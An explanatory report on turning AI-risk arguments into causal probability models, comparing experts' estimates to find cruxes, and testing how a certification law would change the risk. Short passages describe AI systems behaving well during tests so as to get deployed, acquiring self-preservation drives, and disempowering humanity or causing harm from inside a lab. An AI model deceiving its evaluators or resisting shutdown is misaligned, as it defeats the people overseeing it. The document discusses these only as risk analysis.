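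This exercise compared two people with each other, so it gives no score for the machine. It shows that the task is fairly well defined for structure and poorly defined for probabilities. The thesis's figure of 80 per cent is hypothetical. Meyer argues that even if automated extraction reached only 80 per cent of human accuracy, its speed would still let analysts cover whole literatures. According to another passage in the chapter, the two readers also extracted Carlsmith's argument, and AMTAIR's probabilities fell within the range of expert interpretations, but the passage includes no numbers. The two-minute figure is also uncertain, because in the appendix *Bucknall Case Study* Meyer describes that run as one the system *would* complete.

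Scores comparing the machine with people do appear in a different appendix, *The Validation Frontier*. They use a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of the machine's items that are right) with recall (the share of the right items that it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose a person draws 20 arrows and the machine draws 15, of which 12 match the person's. Precision is then 0.8, recall is 0.6 and F1 is about 0.69. Meyer reports F1 scores of around 0.75 to 0.80 for the structure of well-organised arguments, with performance about 20 per cent worse on informal blog posts than on academic papers. Probabilities fell within 0.15 of expert estimates in 70 per cent of cases.

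These results would be respectable for a prototype, but Meyer doesn't name the texts, say how many there were or explain how the scoring worked, so nobody could repeat the comparison from the thesis. The main chapter leaves comprehensive validation to future work and describes what tests "would likely" show. A tolerance of 0.15 is also generous for rare events, since an estimate of 16 per cent would count as a match for an expert's 1 per cent.

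*The Validation Frontier* also gives rough figures for the agreement between the two human readers: about 85 per cent overlap on the main causal links, 70 per cent on variables, and a correlation of about 0.6 between their probabilities. Readers can't check these figures against the published models. *Bucknall Case Study* prints the hand-made structure twice, and the two versions match almost word for word. Two people working independently are unlikely to write the same sentences, so these look like two copies of one extraction. Neither version includes probabilities, so the correlation can't be checked either.

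### How other systems perform

The best independent evidence comes from Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* They took 292 academic papers, each built around one causal diagram drawn by its authors, and removed the diagram and explicit references to it. They then asked ten language models to reconstruct the diagram from the remaining text. The average diagram had 25 variables and 37 arrows. The task is close to what AMTAIR attempts, and the original diagrams are an unusually good reference because they record what the papers' authors believed.

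Claude Opus 4.5 performed best, with an average F1 of 0.535. The models rarely drew an arrow backwards, and 85 to 90 per cent of their arrows had some support in the text, but only 17 to 33 per cent matched arrows in the authors' diagrams. The models tended to find plausible causal claims but miss many of those the authors had thought important enough to draw.

One paper in the collection concerns farming in China's Qinba Mountains. Its diagram has arrows from rainfall, sunshine and the area of arable land to the grain harvest. DeepSeek R1's diagram had none of these three arrows. Rainfall appeared in the model's reasoning about the text, but its final diagram omitted both rainfall and sunshine, and linked arable land to cash crops instead of grain. It also added an arrow from flexible loans to cash crops that is not in the paper's diagram.

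The models scored about half as well on the least explicit texts as on the most explicit ones. This matters for AI governance because arguments about AI risk often leave out steps that their writers expect readers to know. Feedback loops appear in 90.4 per cent of the authors' diagrams. The models performed about as well on these as on diagrams without loops, but a pipeline that ends in a Bayesian network would have to break every loop.

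A low score doesn't always mean a bad diagram, because one text can support many valid causal diagrams, as Feldkamp and colleagues point out. They add that researchers validate such tools in different and largely unconnected ways. Saklad and colleagues partly tested whether this ambiguity explained the low scores by giving the models the exact variable names, so that they only had to find the arrows. The best score was still only 0.551. They conclude that causal reasoning is the main difficulty, though some of the mismatch may come from arrows that the source texts' authors drew without explaining. The models also had only one attempt, with default settings and no human help. They date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do considerably better.

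*The Argument is the Explanation* (2025), which presents a system for checking AI-written risk assessments, reports a much higher score on a related task, with an F1 of 94.44 out of 100 for argument extraction on a standard collection of annotated essays. That task involves identifying the parts of an argument, such as claims and premises. It doesn't require a causal model, and a premise may support a claim without causing what the claim describes. For example, "Most experts expect an accident" is a reason to believe that an accident will happen, but the experts' expectation doesn't cause it. While Meyer was developing AMTAIR, one early prompt led the language model to mix causal claims with logical support, according to *Prompt Engineering*, an appendix on failed and successful instructions.

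Results look better when people correct the language model as it works. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT 5.2 Instant to help plan under deep uncertainty. Starting from a stakeholder's description of the problem in ordinary language, the language model identifies the problem's components, suggests other perspectives on it, combines everything into a single model and writes the Python code to run it. People check and correct the output at each of these four steps.

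Pei and colleagues tried the workflow on two hypothetical problems, limiting pollution of a lake and deciding how a wind-power company should bid in an electricity market. It produced acceptable models of both after a few rounds of correction. The lake problem is a standard exercise with published code that may well have been in ChatGPT's training data, so the electricity case is more informative. They chose it partly because earlier studies had implemented it differently. Neither case involved real stakeholders arguing about a real decision, and Pei and colleagues recommend using the method for a first draft, then doing the usual work with the people affected.

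### What human review can catch

Three kinds of error recur in Meyer's account, and review handles some better than others. Invented content is the easiest to spot. An early AMTAIR prompt led the language model to add variables that weren't in the text but seemed necessary for a complete argument. A reviewer can look for each variable in the text and delete any that aren't there. Reviewers can check probabilities in a similar way if the model file records whether each was quoted from the author, inferred from the author's wording, or supplied by the language model. In the extracted Carlsmith network, most entries would probably be labeled as supplied by the language model.

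Lost reasoning is harder to see because nothing marks what is missing. In *Discussion*, the thesis chapter on objections, Meyer gives the example of a sentence arguing that current methods might achieve alignment, but that economic pressure to neglect safety makes technical solutions insufficient on their own. The system might record one claim about alignment and another about incentives but drop the connection between them. Meyer replies that the alternative is usually no formal model, that people can review the diagram before the system adds numbers, and that the intermediate files are readable. Extraction failures can also expose an ambiguity in the source.

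The reply is fair but incomplete, because reviewers have to read the original argument to notice a missing connection. The comparison of two minutes with four to six hours leaves out this reading time, and Meyer doesn't report how long a careful review takes. Reviewing the machine's diagram would probably still be quicker than starting from nothing. Reviewers could write down the author's main causal claims before looking at the diagram, so that they don't mistake a tidy diagram for a complete one. If the author is available, asking them to correct it would be even better.

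Results can also change from one run to the next. A setting called temperature controls how random a language model's answers are. Meyer settled on 0.3 for structure and 0.5 for probabilities, and notes that some variation remains even at zero. Small changes to the prompt also changed the results dramatically. Meyer suggests extracting the same text several times, since the author was probably clear where the runs agree and the text may be ambiguous where they differ. Agreement is limited evidence of clarity, because every run uses the same language model and can repeat the same mistake.

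Repeated runs are most useful before comparing two authors. Suppose five extractions from one author's paper give chances of deployment ranging from 0.55 to 0.80, and one extraction from a second author's paper gives 0.70. The difference between the two papers is smaller than the variation between extractions from the first, so an analyst has no grounds for saying the authors disagree.

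## Comparing worldviews and finding the cruxes

Once two people's views are in the same model, an analyst can look for their cruxes by swapping their estimates one at a time. The analyst replaces one of the first person's estimates with the second person's, records how far the first person's conclusion moves, and restores the original estimate before the next swap. Then the analyst does the same for the second person.

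Suppose A and B are estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe and accept a tree with two types of world. In the first, one developer gets far ahead of its rivals. In the second, several developers keep level. If w is the probability of the first type, and x and y are the chances of catastrophe in the first and second types, the total risk is

R = w·x + (1 − w)·y.

| Input | A | B | A's risk after adopting B's number | B's risk after adopting A's number |
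|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0.4 | 0.5 | 7.5% (up 0.5 points) | 24% (down 1) |
| x | 0.10 | 0.30 | 15% (up 8) | 15% (down 10) |
| y | 0.05 | 0.20 | 16% (up 9) | 17.5% (down 7.5) |
| Risk with own numbers | 7% | 25% | | |

If a₁, …, aₙ are A's numbers and bᵢ is B's number for input i, the general formula for a swap is

change in A's risk = R(a₁, …, bᵢ, …, aₙ) − R(a₁, …, aᵢ, …, aₙ).

B would shift A's view most by arguing about y, the danger when several developers stay evenly matched, while A would shift B's most by arguing about x. A claim to have found "the biggest crux" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose mind would change.

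Sensitivity is a related quantity, the derivative of the risk with respect to one input. It measures how fast the total moves when that input changes and the others stay put. Here the three derivatives are

∂R/∂w = x − y, ∂R/∂x = w, ∂R/∂y = 1 − w.

In this formula, the effect of a swap is the sensitivity multiplied by the difference between the two people's numbers. For A and y, that is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, or 9 points. If B had agreed with A about y, A's total would have been just as sensitive to y, but y would not have been a crux. Sensitivity analysis of one person's model shows where a change of mind would matter, but finding the cruxes also requires knowing where the other person disagrees.

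A's single swaps add up to 17.5 points and B's to 18.5, rather than to the gap of 18, because w matters more when x and y are further apart. The discrepancy is tiny here but can be large in a chain of steps whose probabilities are multiplied. If A gives two steps 10 per cent each and B gives both 50 per cent, their totals are 1 and 25 per cent, a gap of 24 points. Swapping either step moves A's total by only 4 points but B's by 20, so the two swaps add up to 8 points for A and 40 for B.

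To get shares of the disagreement that add up to the total, an analyst can average each input's effect over every order in which the inputs can be swapped. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. In the first example, it gives 9 points to x, 8.25 to y and 0.75 to w. These sum to 18, but they no longer describe how either person would react to an argument.

Decisions often depend on whether a conclusion crosses a threshold. Suppose A and B would each support a licensing law if they put the risk above 10 per cent. Accepting either B's x or B's y would be enough for A to support the law. Accepting just one of A's numbers would leave B's estimate at 15 per cent or higher, so B has no single crux on this question. To change position, B would have to accept both A's x and A's y, which would lower B's estimate to 7.5 per cent.

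### When agreeing on one point widens the gap

The website for the tree that Herrington's team built does these calculations. One display shows how sensitive the total is to each number. Another compares two worldviews, with two bars for each number, one for each person's swap. A bar points right if the swap would narrow the gap between the totals and left if it would widen it.

In the team's example, one user puts the chance of catastrophe in worlds with several AI systems at 10 per cent and another puts it at 15. If the first user adopted the second's figure, their overall estimate of catastrophe would rise by 2.2 points. If the second adopted the first's, theirs would fall by 2.4. Dividing each change by the five-point difference gives the probability each user assigns to such worlds, 44 and 48 per cent. They therefore nearly agree on how likely these worlds are but disagree about the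 chance of catastrophe in them.

Bars to the left appear when someone who is more pessimistic overall is more optimistic on one point. In a real case from 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, about the six premises of Carlsmith's argument. The last column applies the swap to Carlsmith's original total of 5.1 per cent.

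| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's total after adopting their number |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 6.3% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 5.8% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 7.4% |
| A trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 25% | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.2% |

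The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1 per cent. They were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the rest. If a discussion persuaded him that they were right about the difficulty of building safe systems, the two sides' totals would end up further apart. That would still be progress if they were right, so the remaining gap is a poor measure of whether a conversation went well.

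Carlsmith's largest crux is the fifth premise, which concerns whether people could contain AI systems that had already done enormous damage. Finding this crux didn't resolve the disagreement. He wrote that the superforecasters' arguments had not changed his views much, and that he was unsure how far to defer to their estimates on such long-range questions.

The swaps in the table also compare Carlsmith with 21 superforecasters as if they were one person. The superforecasters' six figures are median answers to separate questions, so together they may not match the beliefs of any actual superforecaster. They also need not multiply to the median total, and here they multiply to 0.2 per cent when the median total is 1 per cent.

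### Disagreement among many people

MTAIR's web model keeps each person's estimates separate, including those of Open Philanthropy's reviewers. The median of the reviewers' totals is 9.15 per cent, but the totals vary dramatically. The model has blanks for the few reviewers who resisted Carlsmith's structure, so the median describes only those who accepted it. Anyone who quotes the 9.15 per cent should mention the blanks as well.

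MTAIR shows the spread of expert opinion by fitting a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over probabilities. In the fitted curve, about 10 per cent of expert opinion lies above a 17 per cent risk and about 5 per cent lies above a 27 per cent risk. An average would hide this spread. If nine experts put a risk at 1 per cent and a tenth puts it at 51 per cent, the average is 6 per cent, the same as if all ten had said 6. In the first group, somebody should find out what the tenth expert knows or has misunderstood.

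MTAIR's modellers acknowledge that the mean is enough for a single decision based on expected value. The spread matters when deciding whether to gather more evidence first, because it roughly indicates how far the estimate could move.

The median can be misleading when a model multiplies uncertain probabilities. When MTAIR adds uncertainty to each of Carlsmith's six estimates, the median total risk falls from 5 per cent to about 0.75 per cent. A chain of two steps shows why this doesn't mean that uncertainty makes the world safer. Suppose each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The average for each step is 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25. The four equally likely products are 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81, which have a median of 0.09 but a mean of 0.25. In a model where humanity is safe only if several things go right, the same uncertainty raises the median risk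 instead.

The mean stays at 0.25 only if the two estimates are independent. In general,

E[xy] = E[x]·E[y] + cov(x, y),

where E is the mean and the covariance, cov, is positive when high values of x tend to go with high values of y. If everyone who gives the first step 0.9 also gives the second 0.9, and likewise for 0.1, the products are 0.81 and 0.01 and their mean is 0.41.

MTAIR fits each premise separately and treats them as independent. This keeps the spread of answers on each premise but discards which answers came from the same person. In one display, the median of the fitted curve is below 1 per cent, although the median reviewer's own total was above 9 per cent. Assuming independence probably explains part of the difference, because it combines one reviewer's optimistic answers with another's pessimistic ones. The upper tail also needs caution, because with only about a dozen reviewers,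 "5 per cent of experts" is less than one person, and the figure comes from the shape of the curve.

### Why experts' estimates differ

Swapping numbers shows where in a model people disagree, but not why they chose those numbers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looks for reasons in a survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Field emailed 1,090 people, mainly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10 per cent replied. Respondents rated their familiarity with eight technical concepts and their agreement with nine statements, which Field had drawn from objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers.

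The answers formed two clusters. In the first, which Field labels "AI as controllable tool", people tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

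These clusters limit what a swap can show. A swap changes one belief and holds the rest fixed, but someone who stops believing in the off switch will probably revise related beliefs too. The true effect of changing that person's mind could be several times what the model shows.

Field also found that the least worried experts knew least about AI safety research. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it.

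The survey can't establish that. People who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it, which would produce the same pattern. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated is only 0.23. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, and their reported average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests only seven of them answered those questions.

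Field's own experiment gives the theory little support. Respondents read one of four short texts and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to show that the warnings had any effect. Perhaps reading a text for a few minutes is too weak a test.

General statements can also make experts look more united than they are. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42 per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19 per cent must have agreed with both statements.

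*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) analysed recorded arguments instead of questionnaires. It used three language models to reconstruct guests' reasoning from 463 transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview series that often covers AI. Two models worked independently, and the third compared and merged their output. This produced 1,130 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, each with its supporting premises. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement.

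The study pairs each of 26 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with each of 43 pessimistic ones and looks for the root of each disagreement, meaning the earliest conflict that does not depend on another. Of the 1,118 pairs, 1,072 contained a real disagreement.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how common the type is |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 36.9% | 28.0% |
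| Forecast | 26.7% | 15.1% |
| Fact | 18.8% | 38.1% |
| Definition | 17.3% | 3.7% |
| Value judgement | 1.2% | 15.1% |

Disputes over definitions made up more than four times their expected share. In a numerical model, a dispute about what "superintelligence" means would appear as a difference in probabilities, and the analyst might ask the parties to look for evidence that could never settle it. Many of the causal disputes were about whether people can design AI systems to behave as intended or whether such systems inevitably develop behaviour that nobody planned. Only 39 pairs disagreed on employment, and 59 per cent of those disagreements had a causal root, usually whether past technologies are a good guide to how AI will affect jobs.

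The tiny share of root conflicts attributed to values is less reliable. Speakers left more than 90 per cent of their value judgements unstated, so the language models had to infer them. Earlier research by two of the same authors found that such models attribute too many conflicts to causal beliefs. The method also biases the result against values because it treats the earliest conflict as the root, and speakers usually describe what will happen before judging it.

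The labels are also debatable. The optimist Yann LeCun holds that people can control AI behaviour through design, and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy holds that controlling superintelligence is impossible. The study classifies this as a disagreement about facts, though it could equally be about forecasts or causes. Because each optimistic conclusion appears in 43 pairs, one oddly worded interview could noticeably shift the percentages.

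### Turning a crux into a forecasting question

Many cruxes concern things that nobody will observe for decades. A conditional forecasting question ties them to a nearer event, such as an AI system causing an accident that costs more than $1 billion before 2030. Each person gives the probability of the event, the chance of catastrophe if it happens and the chance if it doesn't. Here are two invented disagreements between an optimist at 10 per cent and a pessimist at 25:

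| | Probability of the accident | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it doesn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First optimist | 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| First pessimist | 80% | 30% | 5% | 25% |
| Second optimist | 50% | 16% | 4% | 10% |
| Second pessimist | 50% | 40% | 10% | 25% |

The first pair disagree only about whether the accident will happen, so in 2030 they will agree, at either 30 or 5 per cent. The second pair will both change their minds, but their gap will be 24 points if the accident happens and 6 if it doesn't. By their own estimates that averages 15 points, the same gap they have now, so they don't expect to be any closer on average once they know whether it happened.

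To measure how much a question would teach one person, forecasters can use the value of information. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define it as

VOI = H(p) − q·H(p₁) − (1 − q)·H(p₀),

where q is the probability of the event, p is the current estimate of the catastrophe, and p₁ and p₀ are the estimates if the event does or doesn't happen. H measures uncertainty in bits:

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

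Entropy is 1 bit at 50 per cent and 0 at certainty. For the first optimist, the accident is worth 0.469 − 0.2 × 0.881 − 0.8 × 0.286 ≈ 0.064 bits. A more dramatic event that would raise the estimate to 60 per cent, but has only a 1 per cent chance of happening, is worth about 0.011 bits. The formula therefore favours questions that are likely to change someone's mind over ones that would change it a lot but only in an unlikely case. It doesn't measure whether two people would converge, so an analyst needs to calculate that as well.

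Such answers are hard to check against events because only one branch ever occurs. If the accident happens, nobody can observe what people would have believed without it. Dai and colleagues deal with this by averaging over many questions. They gave eight language models 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, and asked for a shorter-term question whose answer would be informative. They then measured how far the market price moved when the answer arrived. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) quotes figures from the benchmark showing that the strongest model averaged 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a baseline that used random moments instead.

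Those models date from early 2026 or before, and more generally capable models scored much higher, so newer ones may do better. Prediction markets are less useful for AI catastrophes, since few people will bet on an outcome that would keep them from collecting their winnings. Analysts have to rely instead on people's stated conditional estimates, as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it brought AI optimists and pessimists together.

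People may also be wrong about what would change their minds. Reber and colleagues tested language models for this problem. They had models forecast 59 basketball games and 15 other events many times each. They counted a factual question as a crux if the forecasts differed on it and its answer might have changed the conclusion. They also asked models to name the cruxes in advance. The predicted cruxes overlapped with the actual ones less than a random shuffle would have. For one possible airline bankruptcy, a model predicted that the crux would be the company's cash reserves, but the forecasts differed on other questions, such as how much weight to give a rival's recent bankruptcy.

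The test included no human forecasters, so it can't show that experts are equally bad at this. But its results are a good reason not to ask a language model for "the main cruxes in the AI debate" and build a workshop around the answer. It is better to collect many separate pieces of reasoning and look for where they differ.

### When people do not share variables or values

All these calculations require people to accept the same variables. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe a dispute among critics of AI in which people often don't. They find that people differ in how likely they think uncontrollable AI is, whose interests they put first and what they mean by words like "safety". Popular accounts divide the critics into an "ethics" camp, concerned with present harms such as discrimination, and an "alignment" camp, concerned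 with future systems that escape human control. Bristow and colleagues consider this division a caricature and argue that the camps overlap, disagree internally and leave out many other positions.

Carlsmith's chain has no variable for discrimination. Someone who thinks biased hiring software is the most urgent problem and human extinction very unlikely can enter only the second belief. The model would display that person as an optimist, next to someone who thinks AI needs no regulation. Swapping that person's numbers with a pessimist's would produce a list of cruxes about APS systems, none of which explains what the person wants governments to do.

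A modeller can add more outcomes and let each user set weights for them. The analyst can then swap the weights between users like any other input. If swapping every probability leaves both people's recommendations unchanged but swapping the weights reverses them, the dispute is about values. This works only for people willing to put extinction and discrimination on one scale, and some will refuse on principle. In that case, the analyst can report the outcomes separately and check whether both sides would accept the same policy for different reasons. Bristow and colleagues think such agreement is possible, because the supposed camps already support many of the same policy proposals.

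When people reject the model's structure, the analyst needs a second model. Swapping single inputs between two differently built models makes little sense, but the analyst can still compare their results for any question that both include, such as the chance that developers will deploy a dangerous system by 2035. Taking the median of completed forms leaves these people out, which removes the deepest disagreements from the data.

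### Worldviews written by a language model

The website for the 2026 tree includes preset worldviews for prominent people. A language model estimated the numbers from their public statements, and the site warns that these people have not endorsed the estimates. The warning is necessary because most public figures have stated at most a total, while the tree needs nine numbers, and many sets of nine give the same total.

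The choice among those sets can change the crux. Suppose a public figure has said only that the risk is 25 per cent. B's numbers from the first example fit that statement, with w at 0.5, x at 0.30 and y at 0.20, but so would w at 0.9, x at 0.27 and y at 0.07. Against the first set, A's largest crux is y, which would move A by 9 points. Against the second, the largest crux is x, which would move A by 6.8 points, while y would move A by only 1.2. A display that attributed either crux to the public figure would be presenting the language model's guess as that person's view.

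The best solution is to ask the person to correct the numbers. Without those corrections, the analyst can generate many sets of numbers that fit the person's statements and keep only the cruxes that matter in nearly all of them. In this example, the analyst would probably keep x and drop y.

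## Estimating what a policy would change

The right intervention in a model depends on the kind of policy. An analyst can represent a ban by fixing a variable at one value, so that "the developer releases the system before testing it" is false in every case. A fine leaves the developer a choice, so the analyst lowers the probability of early release. A new institution, such as a review board, may need a new variable for its decision, with arrows from whatever the board can inspect and an arrow to the release.

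Adding a variable takes more work but exposes assumptions that a single lower probability would hide. Suppose a review board rejects 90 per cent of dangerous systems and developers obey 80 per cent of those rejections. The board then stops 72 per cent of dangerous releases. An analyst who enters only "72 per cent" gets the same risk estimate but can't tell whether the board needs better tests or stronger powers.

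Representing one policy may also require several changes to the model at once. *AMTAIR* gives the example of controls on computing power, which could affect technical progress, company behaviour and international competition. Meyer suggests entering a range of values when nobody knows how well a policy will be enforced.

### Seeing a certificate and requiring one

Suppose safety certification is voluntary and certified AI systems cause far fewer accidents than uncertified ones. It is tempting to conclude that compulsory certification would bring every system down to the lower rate. But careful developers may be both more likely to seek a certificate and less likely to build a dangerous system. Here are some invented figures, with one system per developer:

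| Developers | Share of all developers | Share who certify | Accident rate with a certificate | Accident rate without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50% | 80% | 1% | 2% |
| Careless | 50% | 20% | 8% | 10% |

Careful developers make four-fifths of the certified systems, so the accident rate among certified systems is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 per cent. The rate among uncertified systems is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.4 per cent. Certification seems to prevent six accidents per hundred systems.

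If a law made everyone certify, half the developers would still be careless, and the accident rate would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 4.5 per cent. If nobody certified, it would be 6 per cent. Certification itself therefore prevents only 1.5 accidents per hundred systems, and the rest of the gap comes from who chooses to certify. The current rate, with half of all systems certified, is 5.4 per cent, so the law would lower it by less than one percentage point.

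The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator to mark this distinction. P(accident | certified) is the accident rate among systems that we observe to be certified. P(accident | do(certified)) is the rate if somebody makes every system certified, whatever its developer would have chosen. To calculate the latter, the analyst deletes the arrows leading into certification, sets it to "certified" and leaves the rest of the model alone. In this example:

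P(accident | certified) = Σ P(type | certified) × P(accident | certified, type)

P(accident | do(certified)) = Σ P(type) × P(accident | certified, type)

The sums run over the two types of developer. A voluntary certificate is evidence that the developer is careful, but a compulsory one is not.

If the diagram left out the developer's type, the analyst would have no arrow to delete and would wrongly predict an accident rate of 2.4 per cent under the law. The do-operator assumes that everyone complies. If all the careful developers obey the law but only 60 per cent of the careless ones do, the rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 10) = 4.9 per cent.

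### AMTAIR's certification example

*AMTAIR* sketches how an analyst might evaluate a law that requires developers to demonstrate a system's alignment before deploying it. The example starts with a 0.7 probability that a misaligned system gets deployed. Meyer suggests, by analogy with regulation in other fields, that certification might be 80 to 90 per cent effective, and lowers the probability to between 0.1 and 0.2. The remaining probability accounts for developers who evade the law and regulators who serve the industry. The risk of existential catastrophe then falls from about 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent.

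Meyer offers this as an illustration and doesn't report running it in the software, so it is worth redoing the arithmetic. If all the risk passes through deployment and nothing else changes, the risk falls in proportion:

5.1% × 0.1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.7%

5.1% × 0.2 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.5%

Meyer's 1.2 per cent lies within this range, but it is slightly higher than the stated effectiveness implies. Cutting 0.7 by 80 to 90 per cent leaves 0.07 to 0.14, which gives a risk of 0.5 to 1.0 per cent.

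The 0.7 is harder to justify. Meyer attributes it to Carlsmith's original model, but neither Carlsmith's six premises nor the reworded versions in his appendix give the probability that a developer deploys a misaligned system. His closest estimate is the 65 per cent chance that all deployed systems together do a trillion dollars of damage.

The network that AMTAIR extracted from his report does include a 0.70, as the overall probability of deploying a potentially misaligned system. But that network has no arrow from misalignment to deployment. The analyst would have to add one to model a certification law that treats safe and dangerous systems differently.

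Carlsmith's 5 per cent also allows for regulation, which he lists among the reasons why the trillion dollars of damage might not happen. Reducing his total by the estimated effect of a new law therefore counts part of the law's benefit twice. Suppose he had assumed a 30 per cent chance that such a law would pass anyway, and that it would cut the risk by 76 per cent. His total would then imply a risk of 6.6 per cent without the law and 1.6 per cent with it.

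Scaling the risk in proportion also treats deployment as one decision by one developer. Carlsmith points out that as more actors become able to build such systems, it becomes more likely that at least one will be reckless. Suppose five developers each have a misaligned system and decide independently whether to deploy it. If each has a 0.7 probability of deploying before the law, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8 per cent. If the law lowers each developer's probability to 0.15, that chance falls to 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56 per cent. If a single deployment is enough for disaster, the risk therefore falls from 5.1 to 2.8 per cent, whereas proportional scaling would give 1.1 per cent. If the harm instead builds up gradually from many systems, a possibility Carlsmith also considers, proportional scaling is more accurate.

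### When the law works less well than assumed

None of this is evidence that certification works. In the proportional calculation,

new risk = old risk × (1 − e),

where e is the share of dangerous deployments that the law prevents. Anyone who enters 80 per cent will get an 80 per cent reduction. Meyer doesn't name the regulations behind the 80 to 90 per cent, so a reader can't check whether they resemble AI certification.

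The formula is more useful in reverse. To bring a risk of 5.1 per cent below 2 per cent, the law would have to prevent at least 61 per cent of dangerous deployments. An adviser could ask people who have run inspection schemes whether that is realistic.

The law could fall short if some developers work in secret or in countries where it doesn't apply. Others may reapply every year with much the same system until it passes, so the law only delays deployment. People may also trust certified systems too much and monitor them less closely, which would make it easier for a failure to spread. In the table below, this false sense of safety raises the probability of Carlsmith's fifth premise, that the damage grows until it disempowers humanity, from 40 to 60 per cent. This adjustment and the others in the table are invented.

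| Assumption | Probability of dangerous deployment | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No certification law | 0.70 | 5.1% |
| The law works as intended | 0.15 | 1.1% |
| 30% of developers evade it and still deploy at 0.70 | 0.32 | 2.3% |
| Developers get three attempts, each with a 0.15 chance of passing | 0.39 | 2.8% |
| The law works, but people monitor AI systems less | 0.15 | 1.6% |
| Evasion, repeated attempts and less monitoring together | 0.48 | 5.2% |

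With only one of these problems, the law keeps a good part of its benefit, but with all three it is slightly worse than no law. An analyst who tests the problems one at a time would miss this.

The table may understate the risk from evasion, because its figures are based on the assumption that evaders' systems are no more dangerous than anyone else's. If the 30 per cent who evade the law account for 60 per cent of the risk, evasion alone leaves the risk at 3.5 per cent. Tests may also miss the more dangerous systems. Carlsmith argues that an AI system that wants to be deployed has a reason to behave well during tests, so a certification requirement might stop clumsy systems but let deceptive ones through.

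The table may understate the benefits of delay. If developers spend the extra time fixing their systems, a system that passes on its third attempt is safer than it was when it failed its first. The calculation also holds competitors' behaviour fixed, although some might speed up when a rival is delayed.

### The same law in two worldviews

A policy can also fail because the danger doesn't depend on the step it changes. For example, in two invented worldviews, the risk is 5 per cent and there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody builds a dangerous system. In both, there is a 70 per cent chance that the developer would deploy it, which the law would lower to 15 per cent.

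In the *deployment* worldview, the system is harmless until the developer deploys it, and then has a 36 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. In the *laboratory* worldview, it has a 20 per cent chance of causing one from inside the developer's computers, before anyone applies for a certificate. If it doesn't, it has a 9 per cent chance of causing one once deployed.

| Worldview | Calculation without the law | Risk without the law | Risk with the law |
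|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.36 | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| Laboratory | 0.2 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.09) | 5.0% | 4.2% |

Even a law that stopped every dangerous deployment would leave a risk of 4 per cent in the laboratory worldview. Better evidence about how well certification works therefore wouldn't make people who hold that worldview much more supportive of the law. The two groups disagree about whether a system can do serious harm before deployment, and the deployment model has no variable for that.

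People who hold the laboratory worldview have more reason to support rules on security and monitoring during development. If such rules halved the chance of an early catastrophe, the risk in the laboratory model would fall to 3.1 per cent. The same rules would have no effect in the deployment model, which sets the chance of an early catastrophe at zero.

### Estimates from experts and tests

Several recent projects have tried to base such estimates on expert surveys or on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* provides some of the clearest numbers. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. These are the median expert's answers:

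| Situation the experts considered | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| No added assumptions | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards on AI models were to keep the most advanced models' weights private and to protect those models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. The safeguard on DNA orders was to legally require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Together these measures would remove about 89 per cent of the risk that AI adds, or 68 per cent of the total risk.

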